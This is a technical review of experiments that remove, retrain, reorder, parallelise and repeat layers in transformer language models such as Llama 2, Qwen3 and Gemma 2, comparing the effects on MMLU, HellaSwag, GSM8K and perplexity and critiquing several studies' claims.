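Language models that process text recurrently instead of with attention also tolerate losing layers. Men and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from two such models, Mamba 2.8B and RWKV 7B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, Mamba's score fell from 61.84 to 52.38 and RWKV's from 65.98 to 39.73.

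### Retraining after the cut

Gromov and colleagues removed much larger parts of models, always as one continuous block. They compared the stream at the last token before and after a block of $n$ layers:

$$d(x_\ell, x_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell \rVert \, \lVert x_{\ell+n} \rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. For each block length, the block with the smallest average distance was removed. Removing a single block creates only one place where a layer receives unfamiliar input, while removing scattered layers creates several.

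"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tested each model twice, once right after layers were removed and again after a short retraining, called healing. The retraining ran for 5,000 steps on ordinary web text, a total of 164 or 328 million tokens, and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs.

As layers were removed, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped to the level of random guessing. The drop came when 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved the scores modestly and raised these thresholds slightly, so most of the tolerance to layer removal on MMLU was already present in the frozen models.

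Healing affected next-token prediction much more than it affected MMLU scores. Before healing, the loss on web text rose to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU scores collapsed. After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at that point. In Llama 2 70B, this steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model that has lost 60% of its layers can therefore produce reasonable next-token probabilities while scoring no better than chance on MMLU.

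The researchers also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last one, without measuring any distances. Without healing, accuracy on question answering quickly fell towards guessing. With healing, the results were close to those of the more careful method. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the join and doesn't teach the model new facts. Because retraining can make two layers compatible when they weren't before, the healed results are limited evidence of a shared representation, and only the frozen results test for one directly.

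Retraining doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues trained shortened versions of Llama 2 7B on science questions from ARC, adjusting all the weights in one pass through the training set. This improved the scores when less than 30% of the layers were missing and reduced them when more were. The two experiments differ in data, length and method, so 30% is unlikely to be a general limit on recovery. A short run on a narrow set of questions may be a poor way to repair a model that is missing many layers.

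### Multiple-choice scores and generated text

MMLU needs only one token, the letter of the answer, and the right letter has to beat just three others. A model can get much worse at predicting text without changing that ranking. Men and colleagues provide a clear example in a version of Llama 2 7B compressed to use less memory:

| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
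| 1 | 8.37 | 42.88 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.17 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.68 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

With nine layers missing, perplexity was five times as high and the MMLU score was slightly better than at the start. The uncompressed model shows the same contrast between tests. After removing its nine layers, the team also put small MLPs in the gaps and retrained the model:

| Test | Task | Intact | Nine layers removed | After retraining |
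|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 45.39 | 43.96 | 44.47 |
| C3 | Questions about Chinese texts | 43.56 | 39.62 | 40.37 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a continuation | 71.26 | 53.02 | 54.83 |
| XSum | Writing a summary | 19.40 | 0.67 | 4.89 |

The summaries became almost useless, and retraining recovered only a small part of the loss. Men and colleagues write that the score on C3 also fell to nearly zero, but their own results show a drop of only about four points. The larger Llama 2 13B lost less of its summarizing ability. With ten of its 40 layers removed, it scored 17.59 on XSum, compared with 23.45 intact.

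Their main claim is that a model keeps about 90% of its performance after losing a quarter of its parameters. That figure is an average over 13 such tests, some of which can't show any damage. Intact Llama 2 7B scores 33% on a test with three possible answers and 50% on one with two. Both scores are no better than chance, so removing layers doesn't lower them.

The researchers suggest that errors accumulate when a model writes long answers. For example, if an altered model picks the same token as the intact model 95% of the time, and its departures are independent, it has about a 0.6% chance of matching 100 tokens in a row. Many departures are harmless in a summary, which can be written well in many ways, but one wrong digit in a calculation can make every later step wrong.

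Gromov and colleagues tested whether scores fall because the answers are long or because the questions are difficult. In Llama 2 70B, scores on the maths word problems of GSM8K began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. MMLU scores did not fall at first, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and that long answers alone do not cause the drop.

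This evidence is weaker than it looks, because writing out its reasoning reduced the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%. The written steps were not helping it much, so damage to them might not show in the score. The HellaSwag score also began to fall at once, although HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense and requires no calculation. This is possibly because the test compares the probabilities of whole sentence endings, so the score depends on many tokens, much as perplexity does.

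Retraining may not restore everything the deeper layers contribute to factual answers. Sun and colleagues report that the shortened models in an earlier study, *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), did worse on factual questions and long responses even after retraining. This is some evidence against the idea that the missing layers held no knowledge the model needed.

### Effects on the current token and on later tokens

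A layer's update at one position can improve the prediction of the next token, and it can also store information that attention will read from later positions. Skipping the layer at every position removes both effects. Csordás and colleagues separated them in Llama 3.1 70B with a variant of their usual comparison between an intact run and a run with one layer skipped. They skipped the layer only up to a chosen position partway through the prompt, so every layer still ran at later positions. They then compared each layer's update and the predicted probabilities between the two runs at those later positions only.

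When a layer is skipped only up to a certain position in the prompt, any difference at later positions must have come through attention, because that is the only route from one position to another. Suppose the prompt is a word problem about boxes of pens, and the layer is skipped up to and including the number of boxes. The updates at later positions will change if the layer normally stores something about that number for later use, but not if it only refines the prediction of the word that follows the number.

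Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed the later positions substantially, while skipping one in the second half barely affected them, except for a few layers at the top. Since the second-half layers still matter for the model's output, Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction rather than compute results for later positions to reuse.

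A different test on Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the stream at a single position with an average stream, which erases the model's information about that token. On a simple arithmetic problem, this changed the answer's probabilities when done in the first half of the model but had minimal effect in the second half. The pattern was less clear on a question that required two facts.

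Removing late layers isn't safe for long answers, despite these results. The experiment used fixed prompts, so a bad prediction at one position couldn't change the text that came next. When a model writes its own answer, it adds each chosen token to the text and reads it at every later step. An error in the second half of the model can then affect later positions through the chosen token, even if it hardly affects them through the residual stream.

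The results fit less well with the claim that deep layers do the reasoning. Csordás and colleagues used 20 competition maths problems at each difficulty level, and 20 questions for each number of facts to be combined. They found that later layers did not matter more for harder problems, though this would be expected if those problems needed longer chains of computation. But they measured a layer's importance by its effect on later positions, so they would have missed extra computation used only for the current token. Removing layers may also hurt performance on maths simply because maths needs exactly the right token more often than most text does.

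### Self-repair and other hidden contributions

A layer may be doing useful work even when skipping it is harmless, because later layers may change their updates when it is missing and partly make up for its absence. Lad and colleagues call this self-repair, following Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), and suggest it as one possible reason the middle layers are so robust. They did not test it separately from other explanations, such as several layers doing overlapping work.

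For example, suppose that layer 20 adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token and layer 25 normally adds 0.5. When layer 20 is skipped, layer 25 adds 1.7 instead. The score loses 2.0 from layer 20 but gains an extra 1.2 from layer 25, so it falls by only 0.8. Measured by this drop, layer 20 contributed 0.8, but it actually contributed 2.0. If layer 25 had added 2.5, skipping layer 20 would not have changed the score.

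The model can partly make up for a skipped layer without a mechanism that detects missing layers. If a later layer normally reduces the leading token's score, it will reduce it less when that token's lead is smaller. The final normalisation can have a similar effect. If the skip makes the final vector 5% shorter, normalisation enlarges every remaining contribution by about 5%. Contributions that add up to 10 become 10.5, which restores a quarter of the 2.0 lost by skipping layer 20.

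Duplicated work can also hide a layer's contribution. If two layers write the same fact into the stream and one copy is enough, skipping either layer will do no harm, but skipping both will lose the fact. Removing layers together should then do more harm than the separate removals combined. Men and colleagues' perplexity figures fit this. Removing one layer raised the log of perplexity by 0.04, and removing nine raised it by 1.63, about 39 times as much. Some of the excess has another cause. They removed the least influential layers first, so each new layer removed was likely to matter more than the one before.

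Average loss can hide the importance of a layer that matters for only a few tokens. Suppose skipping a layer raises the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand, enough to make a likely token very unlikely, and changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss rises by only 0.005, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.05.

The damage from skipping a layer can also be misleading. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to the stream for every token of every text. The vector carries no information about the input, but skipping the layer could do serious damage because later layers have adapted to the vector's presence. Mean ablation would do no damage, because the average update is that same vector.

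## What happens when layers run in a different order or side by side

Because reordering keeps every layer's update, it tests more directly than skipping whether the layers depend on running in sequence.

### Swapping neighbouring layers

Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of a model did less harm than skipping a layer at the same position, in every GPT-2 and Pythia model they tested. The expansion predicts this, since the original and swapped outputs differ only by $J_b f_a - J_a f_b$, the difference between two interaction terms. Lad and colleagues think the result suggests that some operations in the model commute, but say it needs further experiments.

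Swapping the first two layers was catastrophic in every model. Layer 1 still runs, but one step late, so the damage must come from the order. Layer 2 receives the bare embedding, and layer 1 then receives the embedding plus layer 2's output. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed largely the same.

The sensitivity of individual layers may explain this difference. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, a preprint by an independent researcher, estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm was about 18 in the first layer, between 0.75 and 1.8 in most of the others, and 2.2 in the last. In Pythia 410M, it fell to about 1 in the middle layers, then rose to 12.3 in the last. A last layer that can magnify a change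 twelvefold could turn a swap into a much larger error, but one model from each family is weak evidence.

These norms also make the tolerance of the middle layers harder to explain. In the earlier two-number example, each layer passed on at most a tenth of any change in its input, which guaranteed a small swap error. With a norm of 1, an interaction term can be as large as the update that causes it, and a swap could do as much damage as a skip. But the spectral norm describes only the worst direction, and the actual error can stay small in two ways. Each layer's update may point in a direction to which the other layer hardly responds, so that both interaction terms are small. Or the layers may compute nearly the same function, so that $f_a \approx f_b$ and $J_a \approx J_b$, and the two terms nearly cancel even if they are large.

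### Independent neighbours and similar neighbours

Replacing one layer's weights with a copy of its neighbour's can test whether the two layers do similar work. The model then loses one layer's update and applies the other layer twice. This should do little harm if the layers are similar and much more if they do different work.

Garcia compared copying one layer over its neighbour with swapping the two in several models. In GPT-2 Medium, both gave a KL divergence of about 0.036 for the best pair, which is consistent with the two layers being similar. In Qwen3 8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 (counting from 0) gave 0.056, while copying one over the other gave 0.334. These two layers appear to do different work that depends only weakly on their order. Llama 3.1 8B fell in between, with swaps doing about 30% as much damage as copies on average, though most copies did little damage.

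The Llama result needs replication. Garcia reports a divergence below 0.1 for swaps of all 31 neighbouring pairs. That would include swapping the first two layers, which wrecked every GPT-2 and Pythia model. The preprint also gives two different counts, 26 and 31, for the number of pairs below 0.05. In Qwen3 8B, only 18 of the 35 neighbouring pairs fell below 0.1, all between layers 15 and 30.

The reason models tolerate reordering may change with depth. Lad and colleagues compared what attention and the MLP add to the stream before and after swapping adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. The direction of a component's output mostly stayed close to the original, as expected if neighbouring layers are independent. But when an MLP in the first half of the model was moved one layer earlier, its output was closer to the usual output of the MLP it displaced than to its own. This fits iterative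 inference, because the output then depends more on how far the estimate has progressed than on which layer is running. MLPs in the second half kept producing their usual output, which overlapped little with their neighbours'. The results for attention differed between the models. In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, its output became more sensitive to the layer's position, while in GPT-2 XL it became more redundant. These comparisons use cosine similarity, so they don't detect changes in the length of an update.

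Tolerance falls quickly as the swapped layers get further apart. In Qwen3 8B, the average ratio of swap damage to copy damage was 0.37 for neighbours, 0.79 for layers two apart and 0.96 for layers three apart. Swapping two layers $d$ places apart reverses the order of $2d - 1$ pairs, because both layers also move past every layer between them. That is one pair for neighbours and five for layers three apart, so distant swaps can do more harm even if distant layers don't interact more strongly.

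Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy (2025), in *SkipPipe*, saw a similar pattern while training a small 12-layer Llama model. Swapping two consecutive two-layer stages had a negligible effect on the loss, but swapping several stages or distant ones did more harm. The model could adapt to the swaps during training, so this result is weaker evidence about frozen models.

### Reversing and shuffling a span

Sun and colleagues rearranged whole spans of middle layers in Llama 2 7B. For the median benchmark score, their ranking runs from least to most harmful as follows:

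| Rank | Variant | What the middle layers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looped parallel | Run side by side, three times over |
| 2 | Random order | Run once each, in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| 3 | Reversal | Run once each, backwards |
| 4 | Parallel | Run side by side, once |
| 5 | Skip | Do not run |
| 6 | Middle repeat | Give way to copies of the centre layer |

The comparison appears as curves without a table of scores, so the order of the variants is more useful than the exact gaps between them. Performance fell gradually in every variant except middle repeat, which soon dropped to the level of guessing.

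Running layers in reversed or shuffled order worked better than skipping them, so the layers still added something useful to a stream that came from the wrong place in the stack. If a misplaced layer produced noise, running it would be worse than leaving it out. This is better evidence for a shared representation than tolerance of skips, because a model can work after a skip without making any use of the missing layer.

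Shuffling layers does less damage than reversing them, which is evidence that order still matters. Sun and colleagues suggest that reversal is worse because it is the exact opposite of the trained order, while any shuffle keeps at least some pairs in sequence. The circuit hypothesis also predicts this. But reversal also moves layers further, by about $M/2$ places on average in a long span of $M$ layers, compared with about $M/3$ for a random shuffle. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from layers receiving a stream that is the wrong size or from the wrong stage of processing, even if no particular pair of layers had to run in order.

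Reversing the layers can do less damage than shuffling them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, reordered the layers of trained models and tested them on 60 datasets. Accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.682 when the layers ran backwards and to 0.650 when they ran in a shuffled order. The trained order beat the shuffled one on 58 datasets and the reversed one on 56. The full reversal also moved the first and last layers, which the language-model experiments held in place. The result still suggests that the number of layer pairs in the wrong order does not fully determine the damage.

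*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* measures the effect more exactly in Llama 2 7B. Shuffling a span of about ten layers, from 15 to 25, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. Shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more damage. The paper calls the increase surprisingly low and concludes that several layers work at the same level of abstraction. The increase is low compared with the effect of deletion, since Men and colleagues found that removing nine layers from a compressed version of the same model made perplexity five times as high. But perplexity still rose by almost half, which is a substantial loss for a language model. The result shows that the layers depend on one another loosely, but that their order still matters.

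Tolerance also varies between models. Sun and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B, which also tolerated long skips less well, was especially sensitive to changes of order. Pythia 410M has large Jacobian norms in its later layers, which allow larger interactions between layers. Similar norms might explain the sensitivity of the 6.9B model, but nobody has shown that it has them. The evidence here on newer models such as Qwen3 8B comes only from swapping two layers, so it is still unclear how they would respond to shuffling a long run of layers.

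### Running layers side by side

Sun and colleagues found that running the middle layers in parallel did less harm than skipping them but more than reversing their order. If wrong inputs were the main problem, one would expect reversing to do more harm than running in parallel, because a reversed layer receives a stream that includes updates from layers that should run after it, while a parallel layer receives a stream that is only missing a few updates.

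Averaging the outputs of $M$ layers run side by side keeps only $1/M$ of their summed updates, or about 7% for 15 layers. The longer the span, the closer this comes to skipping the layers entirely. Reversal adds every update at full strength, which may explain why it does better.

Sun and colleagues suggest that looping the parallel layers helps because some layers contribute only when they receive the right input. They found that the best number of loops was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. The scale of the updates alone would also produce this pattern, though this argument isn't in their paper. If each loop through $M$ parallel layers adds $1/M$ of their summed updates, it takes about $M$ loops to add the full sum.

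The two-layer example from earlier, whose intact output is (1.1, 1.11), shows the effect.

| Loops | Output | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 |
| 2 | (1.1025, 1.1025) | 0.008 |
| 3 | (1.158, 1.158) | 0.075 |

Two loops are best for two layers, and a third overshoots by about as much as the first falls short. The error after two loops is also smaller than the 0.014 from swapping the layers. To see why, write out the result of $K$ loops to the same order as the earlier expansion:

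$$x_K \approx x + \frac{K}{M}\sum_i f_i + \frac{K(K-1)}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j} J_j f_i$$

With $K = M$, every update has its full strength, and every interaction between two layers has slightly less than half its strength, in both the right and the wrong direction. A random shuffle gives nearly the same result on average, because any two layers are in the right order half the time. But each shuffle differs from that average, and looping avoids this extra error. This may be why looped parallel execution and random order were the two best variants.

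Two results agree with the scale argument. When the span contained a single layer, three loops did worse than one, because the layer then ran at three times its normal strength. The proportional pattern also broke down at 29 and 31 parallel layers, where Sun and colleagues could not have reached the predicted best number of loops because they tested at most 28. Looping may also be unable to repair a model with nearly all its layers in parallel. The scale argument more specifically predicts that the best number of loops should be close to $M$, but their description of the pattern as roughly linear does not show whether this is true.

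The strongest support comes from *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, which used the same model, Llama 2 7B, but added the updates instead of averaging them. Running about ten layers in parallel, from 17 to 27, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3, almost the same as the 9.1 from shuffling a span of that length. With averaging, a single parallel pass had done clearly worse than a shuffle. The two studies used different spans and tests, but most of that disadvantage seems to have come from averaging, which weakened the updates.

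The scale of the updates can't be the whole explanation. For a span of 15 layers, three loops add only about a fifth of the summed updates and a shuffle adds all of them, yet the looped version still performed best overall. Weak updates may do less harm than updates computed from the wrong input. Later loops may also use the results of earlier ones, as in the painter analogy.

A simple experiment could separate the two effects. Run the layers in parallel $K$ times and add $1/K$ of the summed updates each time, so that the total strength stays constant:

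$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i f_i(x)$$

If only scale mattered, one loop would work as well as many, so any improvement with larger $K$ would have to come from layers responding to one another's output.

Running layers in parallel in shorter groups preserves more of their original order. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, running layers 4 to 29 as 13 parallel pairs cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19 and raised perplexity to 9.1. Running a single block of ten layers in parallel raised perplexity to about the same level, although it changed fewer than half as many layers. The pairs lose only 13 interactions between layers, while the block loses 45, so neighbouring layers may interact more strongly than distant ones. Alternatively, the earlier layers, which only the pairs include, may be more sensitive.

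The practical version of this method departs further from the original model. It splits each pair of layers across two processors and adds their attention outputs together before either MLP runs, so each MLP receives both outputs. With 14 layers of Llama 2 7B arranged in seven pairs, the model generated single tokens up to 1.29 times as fast, and its MMLU score fell slightly from 45.8% to 45.3%.

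### Which tasks depend on order

Sun and colleagues found the steepest losses on GSM8K's maths problems and ARC's science questions. Scores on commonsense tests such as HellaSwag fell more slowly. In the parallel runs, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. They conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on the order of the layers than "semantic" tasks do.

The paper's example of an arithmetic error is a question about the total price of several pairs of shorts, trousers and shoes. The intact Llama 2 7B multiplied $16.50, $22.50 and $42 by three, got $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and added these to get $243. When a few middle layers ran in parallel, the model set up the same calculations but gave the products as $50.50, $70.50 and $142. It then gave their sum as $192.50, although they add up to $263.

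The errors could arise because multiplication takes several dependent steps inside a single pass through the layers, or because the averaging weakened each parallel layer's update. One worked example also isn't enough to conclude that arithmetic is unusually sensitive, since a wrong digit is easier to see than a slightly worse choice of words.

The benchmark results have a similar weakness, because GSM8K and ARC also declined fastest when layers were skipped, which leaves the remaining layers in their original order. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports sharp drops in GSM8K accuracy after middle or deep layers were removed from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Long calculations may be fragile under any disturbance. Showing that they depend on order in particular would require comparing GSM8K scores under reversed and random order, where the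 same layers run at full strength, and checking whether the gap between them is wider than on HellaSwag.

A benchmark's sensitivity also depends on the intervention. The table below shows scores for Llama 2 7B, rescaled as before against guessing and each study's intact model. The first row is for the layer deletions by Men and colleagues, and the second is for the layer pairs from *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*.

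| Change to Llama 2 7B | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Nine layers removed | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 18 layers run as nine parallel pairs | 0.49 | 0.91 |

Deleting layers lowered HellaSwag scores and barely affected MMLU, while running pairs of layers in parallel did the reverse. The two studies altered different layers, so this contrast doesn't establish that layer order matters more for MMLU's exam questions than for HellaSwag's commonsense questions. MMLU scores held up when the parallel pairs covered layers 14 to 28 but dropped as the pairs extended back to layer 12 and then to layer 10, so the damage may come from disturbing layers that matter for MMLU however they are altered. Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU accuracy also fell as the parallel span grew, from 56.1% to 31.1%, while its HellaSwag accuracy fell from 75.6% to 64.1%.

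### What tolerance of a new order can mean

A model may keep its score after its layers are reordered for any of three reasons. The layers may commute, so that each adds about the same thing wherever it runs. They may matter so little that no change to them has much effect. Or the benchmark may be too insensitive to detect the damage.

Skipping the same layers and scoring the result on the same test provides a control for reordering. If skipping does a lot of harm and reordering does little, the layers matter, the test can detect damage, and the order of the layers is relatively unimportant. If both do little harm, the layers may be unimportant or the test may be too blunt, and a finer measure such as KL divergence is needed to distinguish the two. If both do a lot of harm, the task may depend on layer order or may be fragile in general.

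Layers 25 and 26 of Llama 3.1 8B nearly commute. Garcia found that swapping them gave a KL divergence of only 0.001, while removing layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%, an increase in loss of about 0.088. If these two figures were directly comparable, the swap error would be about a ninth of the skip error, because KL divergence grows with the square of the error when errors are small. That is near the ratio in the two-number example. The figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different texts and because an increase in loss equals the KL divergence only when the intact model's probabilities match the text. This pair also had the lowest KL divergence of the 31 pairs.

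In Qwen3 8B, by contrast, removing layer 17 raised the loss by only about 0.025, but every swap tested gave a KL divergence of at least 0.056. Comparing the two measures requires the same caution as before, but the layer seems to matter little and still not commute with its neighbours. Garcia points out that this is possible because two weak updates may still depend on each other. Removing a layer can therefore harm a model less than putting it in the wrong place.

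Running pairs of layers in parallel lowered HellaSwag scores only slightly. This is probably not because the benchmark is insensitive, since deleting layers clearly lowered the scores. The MMLU results are harder to interpret because deleting layers barely changed those scores.

If swapping two layers barely changes the output, the layers may commute, or later layers may have corrected the error (self-repair). Comparing the residual stream right after the swapped pair with the stream at the same point in the intact model would distinguish these explanations. A small difference there would mean that the layers commute, and a large difference that disappears by the output would point to self-repair.

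## What happens when layers are repeated

Repeating a layer adds another update from it to the residual stream, and this usually makes the model worse. Since 2024, however, several people have reported that running certain blocks of layers twice raises a frozen model's scores, sometimes by a wide margin. Many of these reports are based on very small tests.

### Copies of the centre layer

Middle repeat, which replaces the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, harms Llama 2 7B more than skipping the same layers. To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined a version that altered only a few layers around the centre. After a skip, the streams at different depths resembled one another much as they do in the intact model. Repeating the centre layer made the streams less alike, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues compare this to a painter who draws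 wheels on the same canvas several times, until it no longer looks like anything the later painters know how to work on.

Simple addition may account for much of the drift. Suppose that $M$ middle layers each write an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Skipping them leaves out a sum of length $\sqrt{M}$, which is the error. If every copy of the centre layer wrote the same update, middle repeat would add that update $M$ times in place of the original $M$ updates, and the error would be $\sqrt{M(M-1)}$. For five layers, the error is 2.2 from skipping and 4.5 from repeating. For 15 layers, it is 3.9 and 14.5. Real updates differ in length and are not exactly at right angles, but the calculation shows how repeating one layer's output can do more damage than leaving out the output of many layers.

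A repeated block does less harm if it responds to its own output by writing less. Let $g(x)$ be the total update of a block of one or more layers and $J_g$ its Jacobian. To first order, the second pass adds

$$g(x + g(x)) \approx g(x) + J_g\, g(x)$$

If adding the block's first update to the stream doesn't change its next one, $J_g\, g$ is zero and the second pass adds the same update again. If $J_g\, g = -g$, the second pass adds nothing. Refinement lies between these cases. A block that moves the stream halfway to a target will cover half of the remaining distance on the next pass, so its second update is half as long as its first. Iterative inference therefore needs updates that shrink on repetition, and the drift in Llama 2 7B suggests that the centre layer's updates did not shrink enough.

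Sun and colleagues also tried a gentler version, in which Llama 2 7B repeated layers two or three times, but it still performed worse than the intact model. They found one exception in BERT, where looped parallel execution sometimes beat the full model, even when only an added output layer was trained for the altered model. Because that layer was trained, the result doesn't show that extra passes help a model whose weights are all fixed.

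### Averaging the extra passes

Lys and colleagues ran a much wider search. They made Gemma 2 2B run a block of layers three times, trying every possible start and end for the block. They measured accuracy on WinoGrande, which asks which of two choices an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Repeating any block lowered accuracy from the intact model's 68.75%, and repeating some blocks brought it close to chance. If many of these repetitions were harmless, a few should have scored above the baseline by luck. None did, so plain threefold repetition did real harm nearly everywhere.

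They suspected that repetition moves the stream away from anything the later layers saw in training, so they mixed each looped state with earlier ones. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the stream that a normal pass produces at the loop's boundary, and let $F$ be one run through the block. Then

$$h^{(t)} = F(\hat{h}^{(t-1)}), \qquad \hat{h}^{(t)} = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \alpha_i h^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{t} \alpha_i = 1$$

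Plain looping puts all the weight on the newest state. The uniform method gives every state the same weight, $1/(t+1)$. A "moving average" mixes only the newest state with the original:

$$\hat{h}^{(t)} = \eta\, h^{(0)} + (1-\eta)\, h^{(t)}$$

The last method, auto-alignment, takes the dot product of each state with the original state $h^{(0)}$ and applies a softmax to the results, which gives more weight to states that align better with $h^{(0)}$.

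The first two methods make the extra passes much weaker. If every extra pass computed the same update $g$, two of them would add $2g$ in plain looping but only about $0.83g$ with uniform weights. With $\eta = 0.5$, the moving average would add $0.75g$ after two extra passes, and the total would stay below $g$ no matter how many times the loop ran.

The table shows how uniform averaging changed each score, in percentage points, with the standard error of the intact model's score in brackets.

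| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 (1.30) | +0.08 (1.18) | +0.48 (1.20) |
| ARC Easy | −0.29 (0.82) | 0.00 (0.67) | −0.38 (0.85) |
| ARC Challenge | +0.59 (1.46) | +0.34 (1.37) | −0.09 (1.43) |
| GSM8K | +0.98 (1.19) | +0.06 (1.28) | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 (0.43) | +0.12 (0.38) | +0.16 (0.38) |
| MMLU | +0.56 (3.57) | +0.25 (3.11) | −0.55 (3.47) |

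None of these gains is as large as its standard error. Across all three methods, only one of 51 such comparisons shows a gain larger than its standard error. In that one, the moving average raised Gemma 2 2B's GSM8K score from 25.02% to 26.38%, or by about 18 questions out of 1,300. The WinoGrande results are also biased in favor of looping, because Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose which layers to loop. They chose layers 10 to 13 in Gemma 2 2B and blocks at a similar relative depth in the other models, between about 40% and 60% of the way through.

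These standard errors are somewhat too strict, though, because they describe how far a score might move with a different set of questions, and the looped and intact models answered the same ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If 60 answers changed and the looped model came out 18 ahead, the lead would be 2.3 standard errors, since random changes in 60 answers would give a lead of about $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7. If 300 answers changed, the same lead would be about one standard error. The published results don't include the number of changed answers, which would settle this.

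A small real benefit from looping is plausible in Gemma 2. Leaving WinoGrande aside, uniform averaging raised eight of the ten Gemma scores, lowered one and left one unchanged. When Lys and colleagues replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size, uniform looping scored higher than the noise in 14 of 17 comparisons and tied in two. In Llama 3 8B, only one of the four scores other than WinoGrande rose. To explain the difference, the researchers point to Gemma 2's extra normalisation, which may keep repeated updates from growing.

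### Reports of larger gains

The best-known claim that repeating layers can improve a model predates these experiments. In mid-2024, RYS-XLarge took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran to rank open models on six benchmarks. David Noel Ng explains in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) that he made the model by having a version of Qwen2-72B run seven of its middle layers twice, without changing any weights.

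In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, his announcement on the forum Hacker News, Ng (dnhkng, 2026) claims an improvement on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but the results in his longer post show a rise on only five of the six. He also reports that only repeating blocks of about seven layers helped, while repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating longer blocks made the model worse. He concludes that training divides the layers into separate circuits that work only when kept whole.

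Others have since looked for such blocks in other models. On the same forum, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* describes a replication with Devstral 24B, a coding model, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, covers every contiguous block in Qwen3 4B. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested every block of Qwen3 8B. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, proposes a way to predict the best block from the residual stream without trying them all.

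| Model | Layers run twice | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Seven middle layers | Six leaderboard benchmarks | Five rose |
| Devstral 24B | 12–14 | 50 logic questions | 22% to 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7–9 | Short reasoning test | 76% to 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 2–4 | Short reasoning test | 29.4% to 70.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 32 questions on maths and emotions | Combined score up 11.9% |
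| Qwen3 8B | 18–22 | Part of MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | Net gain |

The blocks that help when repeated differ so much in position and length that no simple rule covers them. Mistral 7B's block begins at layer 2 of 32, where repetition should be risky, while the best blocks in Qwen3 lie past the middle. In Qwen3 4B, repeating a single layer gave most of the available gain, contrary to Ng's finding that single layers do nothing. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things suggests that this is because layers in small models are less specialised. According to its summary of Ng's 2026 follow-up on Qwen3.5 27B, repeating a single layer rarely helped, and gains grew roughly in line with the number of repeated layers up to about ten.

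That summary also lists a best gain of 15.6% for the 27B model, with 15.6% more computation. The computation figure is right, because ten extra layers in a 64-layer model add 15.6%, but the identical gain may be a copying error.

Repeating part of a layer may have a different effect from repeating all of it. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* that duplicating only the self-attention once or twice in the initial layers often improved results significantly, with or without further training. In the Qwen3 sweeps, however, repeating whole early layers usually ruined the model. The damage may come from repeating the early MLPs, which would fit the view that the first MLP acts as part of the embedding. Testing this would require a sweep that repeats attention and the MLP separately in the same model.

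### Predicting which blocks to repeat

Panuganti argues that "reasoning circuits" come in two types. Stability circuits lie 10–25% of the way through a model, where the size of the updates stops changing sharply from layer to layer. Magnitude circuits lie in the last 15%, where the updates are largest. The CircuitProbe software runs 10 to 50 short texts through the model, scores every candidate block for each type, and ranks the block by the higher score. It found one circuit of each type in each of the nine models Panuganti examined.

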